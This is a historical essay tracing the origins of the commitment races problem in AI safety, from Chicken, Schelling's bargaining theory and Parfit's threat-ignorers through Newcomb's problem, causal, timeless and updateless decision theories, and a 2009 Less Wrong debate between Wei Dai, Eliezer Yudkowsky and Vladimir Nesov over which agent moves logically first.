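# The origins of the commitment races problem in AI safety

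## Threats, self-binding and decision theory before the AI debate

The commitment races problem arises when agents can fix their future behaviour in ways that others will notice and adapt to. Each agent then has a reason to commit before the others do, so all of them may commit in a hurry, while they still know little, and lock in threats or demands that ruin everyone. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on the forum Less Wrong. He feared that advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by rewriting their own code, could make far more drastic commitments than people can.

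In this literature, a commitment is an act by which an agent fixes its later behaviour. A commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to believe the agent will carry it out.

### Chicken

Chicken is the simplest game in which the problem appears. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. The table gives one set of payoffs that fits the story, with Anna's first in each cell.

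| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Anna drives straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither driver has a choice that is best whatever the other does. If Ben is going to drive straight, Anna should swerve, since losing face scores −1 and a crash scores −10. If Ben is going to swerve, she should drive straight and gain 1. So there are two stable outcomes, one better for Anna and one better for Ben, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. If the drivers can only guess what the other will do, the one symmetrical solution is for each to drive straight at random one time in ten. They then crash once in a hundred meetings and average −0.1 each, slightly worse than if both always swerved.

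Now suppose Anna pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben is watching. She can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone and Ben has to choose between −1 and −10. He swerves, and Anna gets her point. She has gained by destroying one of her own options, which would be strange in a decision that involved only her. This works only if Anna can't get the wheel back and Ben sees her throw it out while he can still swerve. If he doesn't see it in time, she has only lost her ability to swerve.

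If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve and both get −10. This can happen even if both reason sensibly. Suppose Anna cannot yet see into Ben's car and thinks there is a chance *q* that he has already thrown out his wheel. If she throws hers out, she crashes with chance *q* and otherwise wins, because Ben will see what she has done and yield. Her average payoff is 1 − 11*q*. If she keeps her wheel, she has to yield with chance *q* and otherwise gets nothing, on the generous assumption that two drivers who still have their wheels both swerve. Her average payoff is then −*q*. Throwing out the wheel is better if *q* is below one in ten, so Anna has reason to act early, when Ben probably hasn't thrown his out yet. Ben can make the same calculation about Anna. In a commitment race like this one, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed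 to, so all of them commit earlier than would be best for them together.

### Binding oneself in bargaining

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gave the classic account of why such moves work. He reprinted it as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, which he had not read. He then saw the idea repeatedly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, and began writing it down after moving to Yale in 1953.

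Schelling studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. For example, two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and one of them has to back up. Similarly, a buyer and a seller both know that any price within some range would suit them better than no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would give ground rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it, so these facts alone don't determine the price. One of them concedes when he thinks the other won't, and the other won't because he expects the concession. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom to choose. In bargaining, he wrote, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

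A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He can say that he will go no higher, but the seller has little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so he is no longer bluffing. The seller, who can inspect the bet, can accept $16,000 or keep the house.

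Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. A bet of this kind mostly shifts the bargaining from the buyer to the third party. It binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that negotiating with all of them would be impractical.

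Much of the chapter deals with practical obstacles like this one, because a commitment that the other side cannot see or does not understand gives up flexibility for nothing. Union officials who want a wage of $2 may stir up their members until the members would turn on them for accepting less, and they make sure that management notices. American negotiators can hold firm on tariffs when Congress has fixed their position by law and plainly won't reconvene in time to change it. Schelling observed that such cases depend on communicating the commitment persuasively as well as on making it. Making it is hard, and often neither side knows quite how strong it is. Both sides may be able to use the tactic, though seldom equally. For example, a democratic government can let public opinion bind it in ways that a dictatorship perhaps cannot. The tactic always carries the risk that one party fixes on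 a position the other cannot accept and the talks break down.

These points are now commonly taught. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) sort the ways of making a commitment credible into three groups: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The steering wheel example belongs to the first group and the bet on the house to the second.

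Schelling imagined a culture in which anyone who says "cross my heart" is absolutely bound by it, and everybody knows this. Whoever first names a price with those words wins immediately, because the other party can only accept that price or give up the sale. Schelling then made the two parties bargain by letter, so that an oath takes effect when the writer signs but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller's oath to accept no less than $19,000 is already in the mail. There is then no sale, although both wanted one. Both parties have to allow for this possibility before they sign anything.

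It also follows that a party who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows it, because news of a rival commitment cannot deter him from making his own. The other side then has to hold back to prevent the stalemate. A driver in Chicken could get the same advantage by putting on a blindfold, if the other driver saw him do it.

Commitment matters even more for threats than for prices. Schelling was interested in threats to do something the threatener would not want to do, before or after the event, such as ramming a car that fails to give way. The threatener still has a reason to commit to doing it, because if the threat works he never has to. The aim is to leave the other party with the last clear chance to avoid disaster. The essay gives the example of a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop while the other driver watches, which is similar to the steering wheel example,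 though the steering wheel itself does not appear. The commitment has to be conditional. If the threatener simply vows to do the harm, the victim gains nothing by complying, so the threatener must commit to one act if the victim complies and another if the victim doesn't.

The victim can use similar tactics. His best defence is to do the forbidden thing before anyone threatens him, or to commit himself to doing it, because a threat then cannot deter him and would only make the harm certain. He can also make himself hard to reach, or seem too stubborn or too dim to care. But he must do this before the threatener commits himself. After that, being unreachable or disbelieving the threat no longer helps him, and if his stubbornness has not put the threatener off, both lose.

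So the threatener and the threatened both want to commit early, and Schelling saw that this could lead both to commit at once. The risk is greater in practice because commitments become firm gradually and some of the evidence for them comes through newspapers or hearsay. He thought, however, that a party that recognises this danger has a reason to hold off. He also looked at what happens after a threat has failed. Both parties would then like to undo the commitment, since carrying it out serves neither, but they may be unable to work together on it because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and they disagree about which they want.

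The limits on commitment in Schelling's account probably depend a good deal on the world he was describing. He called it remarkable, in a footnote, that people and nations had no simple, universal way of committing themselves, only a number of ambiguous and unreliable ones. He added that in a society where saying "cross my heart" was universally accepted as binding, bargaining theory would shrink to game strategy and the mechanics of communication. Roughly, *The Commitment Races problem* raises the worry that machines able to alter their own code could bind themselves that reliably.

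### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The philosopher Derek Parfit named a case after Schelling in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the robber may kill the witnesses anyway. The man remembers *The Strategy of Conflict* and takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short while. He announces that he loves his children and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit held that it was rational for the man to make himself irrational, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational.

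The underlying question was about the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit called a person who never does such a thing "never self-denying". He also distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who says "I will do X unless you do Y" gives a warning if X would be worse only for the listener, and makes a threat if X would be worse for both. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats. A threat-ignorer never gives in to one, even when he knows that refusing will be much worse for him. Parfit supposed that people are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive one another, so everyone can see these dispositions as clearly as Ben sees the flying steering wheel.

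Two people live on a desert island, both transparent and never self-denying. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he makes the other man his slave by regularly threatening to set it off. He only has to leave the slave a life worth living, since below that point death would be no worse. The slave would gain nothing by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he keeps dialling a secret number.

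The slave can escape if he can visibly turn himself into a threat-ignorer, because the master will then see that threats are useless and that making one would be worse for himself. The master might still make one, but that risk is small, and the slave stands to gain his freedom. Parfit concluded that it is rational for the slave to make this change, and even to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, if he cannot change without that belief. He mentioned in passing that the master had foolishly neglected to threaten, before the slave thought of changing, that he would ignore any such change.

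Then, by bad luck, the master forgets for a moment what his former slave has become, and out of habit threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave knows that the master is a threat-fulfiller, but he refuses, and they both die. Parfit said that the refusal is not rational. The man may not be an irrational person, since he acts on a belief that it was rational for him to acquire, but the act is disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit concluded that an act does not become rational just because it was rational to make oneself believe that it is.

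The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite side. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have, and he at first accepted that the man on the island should refuse the coconut and die. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes how Gauthier weakened this view in stages. Gauthier's next version was that a person should stick to a disposition only while he has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit replied that if being a threat-ignorer had once saved the man's life, then acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so he must still refuse the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed and would soon free him. Gauthier could instead ask only whether the disposition benefits the agent at the moment of acting. But he wanted to show that it is rational to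 keep promises, and being trustworthy does not benefit a person at the moment when he could profit by secretly breaking one.

Parfit's examples do make it hard to call the refusal rational, but they don't undermine the reason for wanting to be someone who would refuse. A man who would hand over the coconut when threatened is not a threat-ignorer. If he is transparent, others can tell, so he becomes a slave again.

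In an appendix, Parfit asked what would happen if a society of transparent people could change themselves in these ways. He thought each person would gain by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever the others did, but that all of them might lose if everyone did so. Those who change early do best, because everybody else still gives in to their threats. As more people change, their threats lose force, and they need to be ignorers to avoid being exploited themselves. Once everyone has changed, nobody profits from threats, but there is always a risk that somebody will foolishly make one.

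This has much of the shape of a commitment race, including the advantage of being early. But Parfit's people can see each other's dispositions perfectly, so they do not bind themselves without knowing how others are disposed to act. His conclusion was fairly hopeful. In a world without deception, it would very probably be best for each person to become a trustworthy threat-ignorer. He also noted that a person would gain nothing by changing if this caused everyone else to make the same change, but he set this exception aside as unlikely in a large population.

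Readers of *The Commitment Races problem* noticed these precedents. One, who had just started *The Strategy of Conflict*, commented that its second chapter was full of ideas resembling the post's core ideas. Another quoted the island passage from *Reasons and Persons* at length. These resemblances suggest that the problem has roots partly outside the forum, but they don't prove influence. The post cites neither Schelling nor Parfit, and it originally dated the discussion from 2016, later corrected to 2009. Schelling was already known on Less Wrong, however. The site had a post about his book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, by the end of 2009. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, from about the start of 2018, listed the value of committing oneself to seemingly irrational acts among the things the community already knew.

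### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

In Schelling's account, a commitment can influence other bargainers only if they see it or at least hear of it. Writers on Less Wrong were more interested in agents that predict what another agent will do. Their usual example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A being that predicts people's choices very reliably, called Omega on the forum, puts two boxes in front of a player. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both.

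If Omega is right 99 times in 100, players who take one box average $990,000, and players who take both average $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever Omega's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. The argument for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or empty, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act that causes the best expected results. Nothing the player does now can change what Omega put in the boxes yesterday, so a player who follows CDT takes both, and nearly always leaves with $1,000. A CDT driver who sees the other driver's wheel fly out of the window swerves, and a CDT islander hands over the coconut. CDT agents still have good reason to make commitments. If such an agent could rewrite itself before Omega made the prediction, it would make itself take one box,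 because doing so would cause the million to be there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Less Wrong and a writer on AI risk, regarded the need for such precommitments as a defect. He outlined his alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He imagined two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, each working out 123 times 456. Someone who didn't know the answer and reads 56,088 on Mars knows at once what the one on Venus shows, before any signal could pass between them, because both displays depend on the same arithmetical fact. A decision procedure is also a computation, so if Omega predicts by working through the player's own procedure, her choice and Omega's forecast are related in the same way. A TDT agent therefore chooses as though it were determining the output of the procedure it shares with its predictors, takes one box, and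 gets the million. Two TDT drivers with identical procedures would both swerve, because they must act alike and the alternative is a crash. Parfit had set aside as an exception the case where one person's change brings the same change in everyone else. In TDT this is the ordinary case, except that the link is a shared computation rather than a cause.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and early contributor to the forum, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in the same year. An ordinary agent first updates, revising its probabilities in light of what it has seen, and then picks the best act. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of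 $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 on average. Once the coin has come up heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that updates refuses, while a UDT agent still pays.

An updateless agent keeps acting on its earlier judgement, even after learning something that makes the policy look bad on this occasion. The coconut case is a harsher example. Suppose freedom on the island is worth 100, slavery 1 and death 0, and the master has a one in a hundred chance of a lapse. At the start, the policy of always refusing has an expected value of 99, and the policy of giving in has a value of 1. An updateless islander therefore refuses the coconut and dies, which Parfit called irrational. It cannot make an exception for real threats, because the master would see the exception and start threatening again. Kokotajlo remarked in *The Commitment Races problem* that going updateless is like making a whole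 bunch of commitments at once. It also means relying on whatever the agent believed at that early point, and some of those beliefs may have been foolish.

Prediction also changes what it means to move first. A choice comes logically first when others take it as given while deciding what to do, even if it happens later. Omega decides on Monday whether to fill the box by predicting what the player will choose on Tuesday, so the player's choice comes logically first. Similarly, if Anna predicts on Monday that Ben will drive straight in Tuesday's game of Chicken and therefore resolves to swerve, Ben has moved first. He only had to be the sort of driver who does not swerve, and to have settled that without first considering what sort of driver Anna is; he did not need to throw his steering wheel out of the window.

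Anna can try the same thing. Each wants the other to take their choice as given, which means fixing a policy before thinking very hard about the other. If both succeed, they crash. TDT gives clear guidance when an agent faces copies of itself or a predictor that responds to its choice, but much less when two different agents each reason about how the other's decision depends on their own. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky listed the question of who acts first in such negotiations as an open problem. He warned that pursuing it led very quickly into dangerous territory, like "trying to throw the steering wheel out the window while playing chicken".

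## The 2009 exchange over who moves logically first

On 19 August 2009, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game in which, he said, TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins. Yudkowsky's reply included the warning about the steering wheel. The argument that followed was largely about which agent gets to move logically first, and it contains much of the commitment races problem, ten years before Kokotajlo named it.

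Dai was attacking the post's claim about reflective consistency. Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory to have this property, meaning that an agent that follows the theory and can rewrite its own code would see no reason to switch to a different one. He held that CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that could rewrite its code would turn itself into a crippled and inelegant form of TDT. He said that TDT passes on problems where the payoff depends on the type of decision an agent makes and not on the exact algorithm behind it.

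### Dai's game

The game is built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Dai used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the opponent does. A CDT agent therefore defects, and two CDT agents get 1 point each when they could have had 5. Two TDT agents who know that they reason alike expect to make the same choice, so they compare 5 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

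In Dai's version, Omega runs a game with three players. Two are AIs that Omega has built. Both run TDT and cannot modify themselves, but one tries to maximise the number of paperclips and the other the number of staples. A contestant designs the third player. Omega's AIs first read the source code of the contestant's AI, which Dai thought fair because the contestant knows how they work. Omega then picks two of the three players at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, without knowing whom they are facing. The contestant has to decide what kind of AI to submit.

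Suppose she submits an agent that runs CDT. Each of Omega's AIs can reason that, if it plays, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent, which will make the same choice, or the CDT agent, which will defect regardless. Cooperating then brings 5 or 0 with equal probability, or 2.5 on average. Defecting brings 1, because both players defect. So Omega's AIs cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If she submits a TDT agent instead, all three cooperate and hers gets only 5.

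She should therefore submit the CDT agent, whether she follows CDT or TDT herself, because Omega's AIs read the code she submits and her choice causally affects what they do. Dai then supposed that the contestant runs TDT, has to play in person and can rewrite herself. If enough is at stake, she will rewrite herself into an agent that defects. Omega's AIs cannot modify themselves, so she need not worry that her decision to change implies the same decision in them. This seems to be a case where a TDT agent would want to stop using TDT.

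Dai called the general pattern the problem of "stupid winners". He said he would feel a lot better if somebody could explain it as a reasonable outcome. He also wondered if he sounded like a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem who asks why the people he considers stupid keep getting the million.

The CDT agent gains because nothing the others do can influence its move. Omega's AIs have to take its defection as given, and since they don't know whom they are facing, they cannot punish it without also defecting against each other. With Dai's payoffs, cooperating gives them an expected payoff of 5 times the probability of meeting another TDT agent, and defecting gives them 1, so they keep cooperating as long as that probability is above one in five.

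Another participant turned the example into a question about evolution. In each of two parallel universes, a child is born into a large population of TDT agents. Alice is a TDT agent like everyone else. Bob, in the other universe, has a random mutation that makes him use CDT. Both go through life playing the game with neighbours who cannot tell which decision theory they use. Bob does better, and the commenter asked what would keep the number of Bobs small. With Dai's payoffs, it seems that nothing would for a long time. If a share *p* of the neighbours are cooperating TDT agents, Alice averages 5*p* and Bob averages 6*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always one point more. The TDT agents do better by defecting only when they are down to a fifth of the population, and from then on everyone gets 1.

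### Threats in both directions

Yudkowsky first replied that the game fell outside the class of problems he had claimed TDT could handle. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's behaviour depends only on what the player chooses, but in Dai's game, Omega's AIs respond to how the contestant's move depends on theirs. They respond differently to an agent that will defect regardless than to one whose move is tied to theirs.

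He also saw that Omega's AIs could respond by adopting a policy of always defecting if the contestant submits a CDT agent, to give her a reason to submit a TDT agent. The table gives each AI's average score when it is picked, first for the contestant's AI and then for each of Omega's.

| | Omega's AIs put up with a CDT agent | Omega's AIs defect if they see a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| **She submits a CDT agent** | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
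| **She submits a TDT agent** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If she expects Omega's AIs to tolerate the CDT agent, she submits it. If she expects them to punish it, she submits the TDT agent. Dai accepted that there were now at least two equilibria, or stable outcomes, and asked another commenter who had made a similar point how to select between them. Each of Omega's AIs would lose 1.5 points by punishing, so by Parfit's definition their policy would be a threat rather than a warning. The threat works if she takes their policy as given when she designs her AI, but if they take her design as given when they form their policy, she gets her 6 points.

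Dai tried to remove this complication by having Omega build its AIs after the contestant has finished, with her code written into their beliefs as a fixed fact and no mention of her. Yudkowsky objected that the AIs might still infer that she exists and see that she made the real decision to defect when she submitted the CDT agent. He added that the phrase "hard code" should be a warning sign that one is trying to fix in place something that does not naturally stay fixed.

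Dai changed the game again so that the contestant plays for herself. Omega's AIs read her code and move first, and she sees their move before she makes her own. If she runs CDT, she will defect whatever they have done. They know this and cooperate anyway, for the same reason as before. If she runs TDT, she would like to turn herself into a CDT agent before the game starts. Omega's AIs can try to deter her with a policy of defecting if she does, but she can try to deter them from adopting that policy by resolving to change regardless. Dai asked who wins, and his only answer was whoever moves first logically. He didn't know what happens if everybody moves at once in the logical sense.

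This is a small-scale commitment race. Each side gains if the other treats its policy as settled, and if both hold to their policies, every player gets 1 instead of the 5 they could all have had. But Dai was asking which side would win, and he didn't dwell on the possibility that both would lose.

Dai suggested that one of the two threats might be more believable. Suppose everyone knows that most of the players were CDT agents from the start. Omega's AIs see a player's code only after any change, so they cannot tell an original CDT agent from a convert. Punishing both would mostly punish players who never chose to become CDT agents and whom no policy could have deterred. That makes the threat against converts hard to believe, and the contestant's resolve to convert much easier to believe. Dai said he didn't know how to formalise credibility among TDT agents, but that the idea seemed to make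 intuitive sense.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor to the forum's work on decision theory, pointed out that if agents commonly turn themselves into CDT agents for gain, anyone who meets a CDT agent will suspect that it was converted for this purpose. The original CDT agents would then lose credibility along with the converts, and the agents would have to settle among themselves which of them gets to look like which kind of agent. He concluded that first-mover positions are a limited resource. The same limit applies to Parfit's threat-fulfillers, and the early ones do best. Dai thought Nesov's remark was a step towards solving bargaining between TDT agents, but said his own point was that people who are not yet TDT agents may not want to become them.

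### The cardboard sign

Yudkowsky's main answer to the stupid winner was that it need not be an agent at all. He argued that Dai, by assuming that some player's decision has no logical consequences for anyone else's, was reducing the game to a Prisoner's Dilemma with some chance of playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If the cardboard is rare enough, a population of TDT agents may well go on cooperating, and the cardboard then scores higher than they do without being smarter or more rational.

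Yudkowsky saw that this argument could be turned against him. A piece of cardboard labeled "only take box B", meaning the opaque box, does better at Newcomb's problem than a CDT agent, and he counted that against CDT. So he asked who writes the sign, and why that one and not another. If nobody wrote it, it really does go logically first, but it is only cardboard and cannot adapt to anything more complicated. If the contestant wrote it because she expected Omega's AIs to respond by cooperating, then her choice depends on theirs, and it is no longer clear that she has gone first. Yudkowsky thought she was reasoning like a TDT agent about how others would respond to her choice of algorithm while insisting that this choice came before their response, which he called begging the question.

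The objection is strong against the contestant but much weaker against Bob. Nobody chose Bob's mutation expecting it to achieve anything, and Yudkowsky accepted that such a player moves first. He even allowed that a small group of agents, whose reasoning is unrelated to a large group's but who can't be told apart from it, might decide to defect because they know the large group will cooperate anyway. He added that this assumes the small group can go logically first, and he thought the key issue was that his theory of logical order was incomplete.

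Dai agreed that it was a big piece of the puzzle but guessed that solving it would not fully solve the problem of stupid winners. He argued that a CDT agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself and collect the million, while a TDT agent that could not rewrite itself to win Dai's game would surely be worse off. He asked whether Yudkowsky, if he had to choose, would prefer an agent that is reflectively consistent or one that wins.

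Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the example in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, restating it for logical decision theories (LDT), the later name for the family that includes TDT. One CDT agent enters a tournament of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with 99 LDT agents. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone to avoid defecting against each other, and the CDT agent defects against them all. The comparison is flawed because the CDT agent has 99 cooperators to play against and each LDT agent has only 98. A more exact version on Arbital, where the piece appeared, gives an LDT agent and a CDT agent the same task of playing alongside 98 LDT agents. The CDT agent still does better, scoring 6 points a game to the LDT agent's 5 on Dai's payoffs.

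The counterargument in the piece is a story about a $20 bill lying in the street. Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if the output of the LDT algorithm is to pick up the bill. A CDT agent can safely take the money, but an LDT agent should leave it. The example suggests that the CDT agent is just in a luckier position, because the bombing doesn't depend on its choice. But someone deciding what kind of agent to build may want to build the luckier one, and the contestant faced that decision from the start.

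A later post on the forum, *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, helps explain where the trouble comes from. If all players have the same utility function, and so value every outcome alike, then universal use of UDT gives each of them the best result they can expect, and no player gains by switching. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because its players value the same outcome differently. The maker of paperclips and the maker of staples can cooperate because they reason alike, but an outsider who reasons differently can gain at their expense.

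### Whether it pays to compute less

Early in the exchange, Dai proposed a rule for finding the logical order of decisions. If one agent has reliable information about another's code and enough computing power to simulate it, and the other cannot simulate the first, then the simulated agent decides first. It can treat the simulator's choice as depending on its own, while the simulator has already worked out what the simulated agent will do and has to take that as given.

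Yudkowsky accepted that moving second is usually bad. In Chicken, he wrote, it lets the opponent always throw the steering wheel out of the window and get away with it. Under Dai's rule, this makes the ability to predict other drivers a handicap, which Yudkowsky refused to accept. He argued that an agent with more computing power can always use less of it, and an agent with more knowledge can always follow the strategy it would have followed with less. He considered it a sure sign of reflective inconsistency if a theory makes agents regret having more computing power or knowledge.

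He then argued that, since both players want to move logically first, probably neither will, and that the solution does not involve a fixed order of decisions. One commenter suggested that the players might randomise instead, as in games where both choose at the same time, but had not worked the idea out. Anna and Ben would still crash occasionally if they randomised.

Because both sides want to go first, neither can count on doing so, but that doesn't mean either will refrain from trying. In a game of chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, neither has moved first in the sense of making the other give way, and they crash. Yudkowsky's argument is as consistent with this outcome as with both drivers holding back, so it doesn't show which will happen.

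Dai replied that a TDT agent may be unable to give up computing power as Yudkowsky described. Its decision to use less may be correlated with its opponents' decisions to do the same, so nobody gains an advantage. Or an opponent may not trust it, since a weaker opponent cannot simulate it to check. An agent that really lacks the power, and is known to lack it, avoids both problems and seems to get the first move without having to give anything up.

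He gave a second example in which more computing power leads to a worse outcome. Two agents that reason in similar but not identical ways play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. If they are updateless, the second can still treat its decision as correlated with the first one's, and both may cooperate. But if the second has enough computing power to simulate the first exactly, it has no uncertainty left about the first one's move, so the correlation disappears. The second then defects, and the first, expecting this, also defects, so each gets a payoff of 1. Dai remarked that the second player might do better if it did not try to be maximally correct.

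Nesov asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection. Dai answered that in his formulation of UDT it has no choice, because the agent doesn't optimise over what to calculate. A separate part of the algorithm determines that, which he called the mathematical intuition subroutine and treated as a black box. The example is therefore partly about a gap in UDT, and he added it to his list of unsolved problems. Still, the agent in the example loses because it found something out, and it would have done better by not doing the calculation.

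Yudkowsky thought computing power was a red herring. TDT needs very little of it on simple problems, and he thought the contest over who moves first was about the logical structure of the situation. "I think it'd be pretty odd if the agents were competing to be stupider," he wrote. An agent too weak to follow the loop of simulating an opponent that is simulating it could not use TDT at all. He thought that winning the first move might take a much more extreme kind of craziness, such as deciding to believe something while knowing that it doesn't follow, or being a driver who is going to throw out the wheel and doesn't care what the other driver has resolved. Probably only minds produced by natural selection would find such reasoning compelling. He speculated that civilisations descended from such minds might manage to move first this way, but he considered it far too dangerous to try in real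 life.

Yudkowsky said that nobody had yet established to his satisfaction that TDT produces stupid winners. A central intuition behind his work on decision theory was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should not harm a rational agent. Dai could have agreed that a good theory ought to meet this standard, but his examples were evidence that the theories they then had did not. Yudkowsky's answer left open how a theory could meet it.

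### When moving second helps

Yudkowsky had asked for counterexamples to his claim that moving second is a disadvantage, and he got several. One commenter said that it only seemed so because people kept choosing examples where it was. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plans while keeping his own secret has the advantage. This is an advantage of being logically second, even if it also helps to reach a hill first. The commenter's other example was a buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair market price, where each may prefer the other to suggest a figure first.

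Schelling's bargainers want to go first, probably because both already know the range in which a deal is possible. The commenter's two bargainers don't know that range, so an opening offer gives away information that the other side can use.

The advantage of going second is clearest in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who knows the other's move can always win. Yudkowsky tried to describe this too as a kind of first move. He would choose a conditional strategy, such as playing rock if the opponent plays scissors, then simulate the opponent and play accordingly. Dai asked what Yudkowsky would do against an opponent whose move depended on the first googolplex digits of pi, if the opponent could compute them and he couldn't. The conditional strategy requires predicting the opponent's move, which Yudkowsky couldn't do in that case.

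Yudkowsky agreed that the player with the most computing power might win a game like this, and asked what would happen if both had exactly the same amount. He imagined a tournament between programs that can read each other's code. Each has 100 million steps of computation and no source of random numbers, and loses two points if it stops without naming a move. Dai, the cryptographer, thought this was easy to solve. Each program should apply the hash function SHA-512 repeatedly to a starting number until its steps have almost run out, then turn the result into a move. The opponent can read the starting number, but a shortcut is very unlikely to exist, so it would have to use its own steps to repeat the calculation.

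In rock-paper-scissors, every agent has reason to compute as much as it can and be as hard to predict as possible. Agents are tempted to compute less only in games like Chicken, where an opponent who foresees a fixed choice does best by giving way. This limits the scope of the stupid winner problem, though bargaining and threats mostly resemble Chicken.

### Logical threats

Yudkowsky proposed that in such cases an agent should be selective about what it responds to. It should not give in to most logical threats, because doing so gives others an incentive to make them, but it should respond to offers that it wants others to have an incentive to make. Suppose an opponent has predetermined to destroy the universe, itself included, unless it gets a ransom. The agent should have predetermined to refuse and die along with the opponent, even if the opponent has also predetermined to ignore the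 agent's decision. If the opponent instead offers to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits both, the agent should have predetermined to accept.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that the contestant in Dai's game may know how others will respond to an action, but she can't take that response for granted, because they can choose to respond differently.

Yudkowsky's agent is Parfit's threat-ignorer, and the ransom case ends like the coconut case. Parfit called the refusal irrational, but in Yudkowsky's version it is the right decision, because others can profitably threaten an agent that would give in at the last moment.

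The rule depends on telling a threat from an offer, which is easy in the ransom and silver cases but harder in Dai's game. Omega's AIs say, in effect, that they will defect if the contestant submits a CDT agent. Since defection hurts both sides, she can regard this as a threat and ignore it. But the AIs can regard her CDT agent as an attempt to exploit them and refuse to reward it. If each side believes it is the one resisting pressure, both refuse to back down under Yudkowsky's rule, and everyone gets 1.

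Nobody in the exchange drew this conclusion, and Yudkowsky's view of how rational agents behave made it easy to miss. Dai had offered another example, in which two of three TDT agents believe they are perfectly correlated with each other and the third believes it is correlated with neither. The two cooperate and the third defects, so their beliefs turn out to be correct. Yudkowsky doubted that such a situation would last. He thought agents would start in universal defection and have strong reasons to escape it and form the largest cooperating group they could. Dai saw only two ways for them to do this, by converging on the same obvious decision theory or by deliberately making their moves depend on each other's. He considered both weak compared with proving one's source code or merging securely with the other agent. Agents that share a theory may still differ in their values and prior beliefs,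 and one outside a large correlated group may prefer to stay outside.

A reader called RickJS raised the possibility of the crash in a long, rambling comment in the thread on 28 August. He pointed out that driver A might throw out his wheel, then look up and see driver B's steering gear already in the air. One reply called the comment incomprehensible and advised him to write up his ideas one at a time.

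Yudkowsky's advice to people building AI was about keeping an advantage over other agents, and it did not include a warning that an AI might bind itself before it had thought enough. An agent may sometimes be able to defect and get away with it if it belongs to a small group whose reasoning is uncorrelated with everyone else's. It cannot join such a group on purpose, because others who reason like it would try the same thing. Being uncorrelated might therefore be a resource that nobody can renew, and he advised the programmers of a friendly AI not to use it up carelessly.

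## Extortion between agents that never meet: the debates of 2010 to 2018

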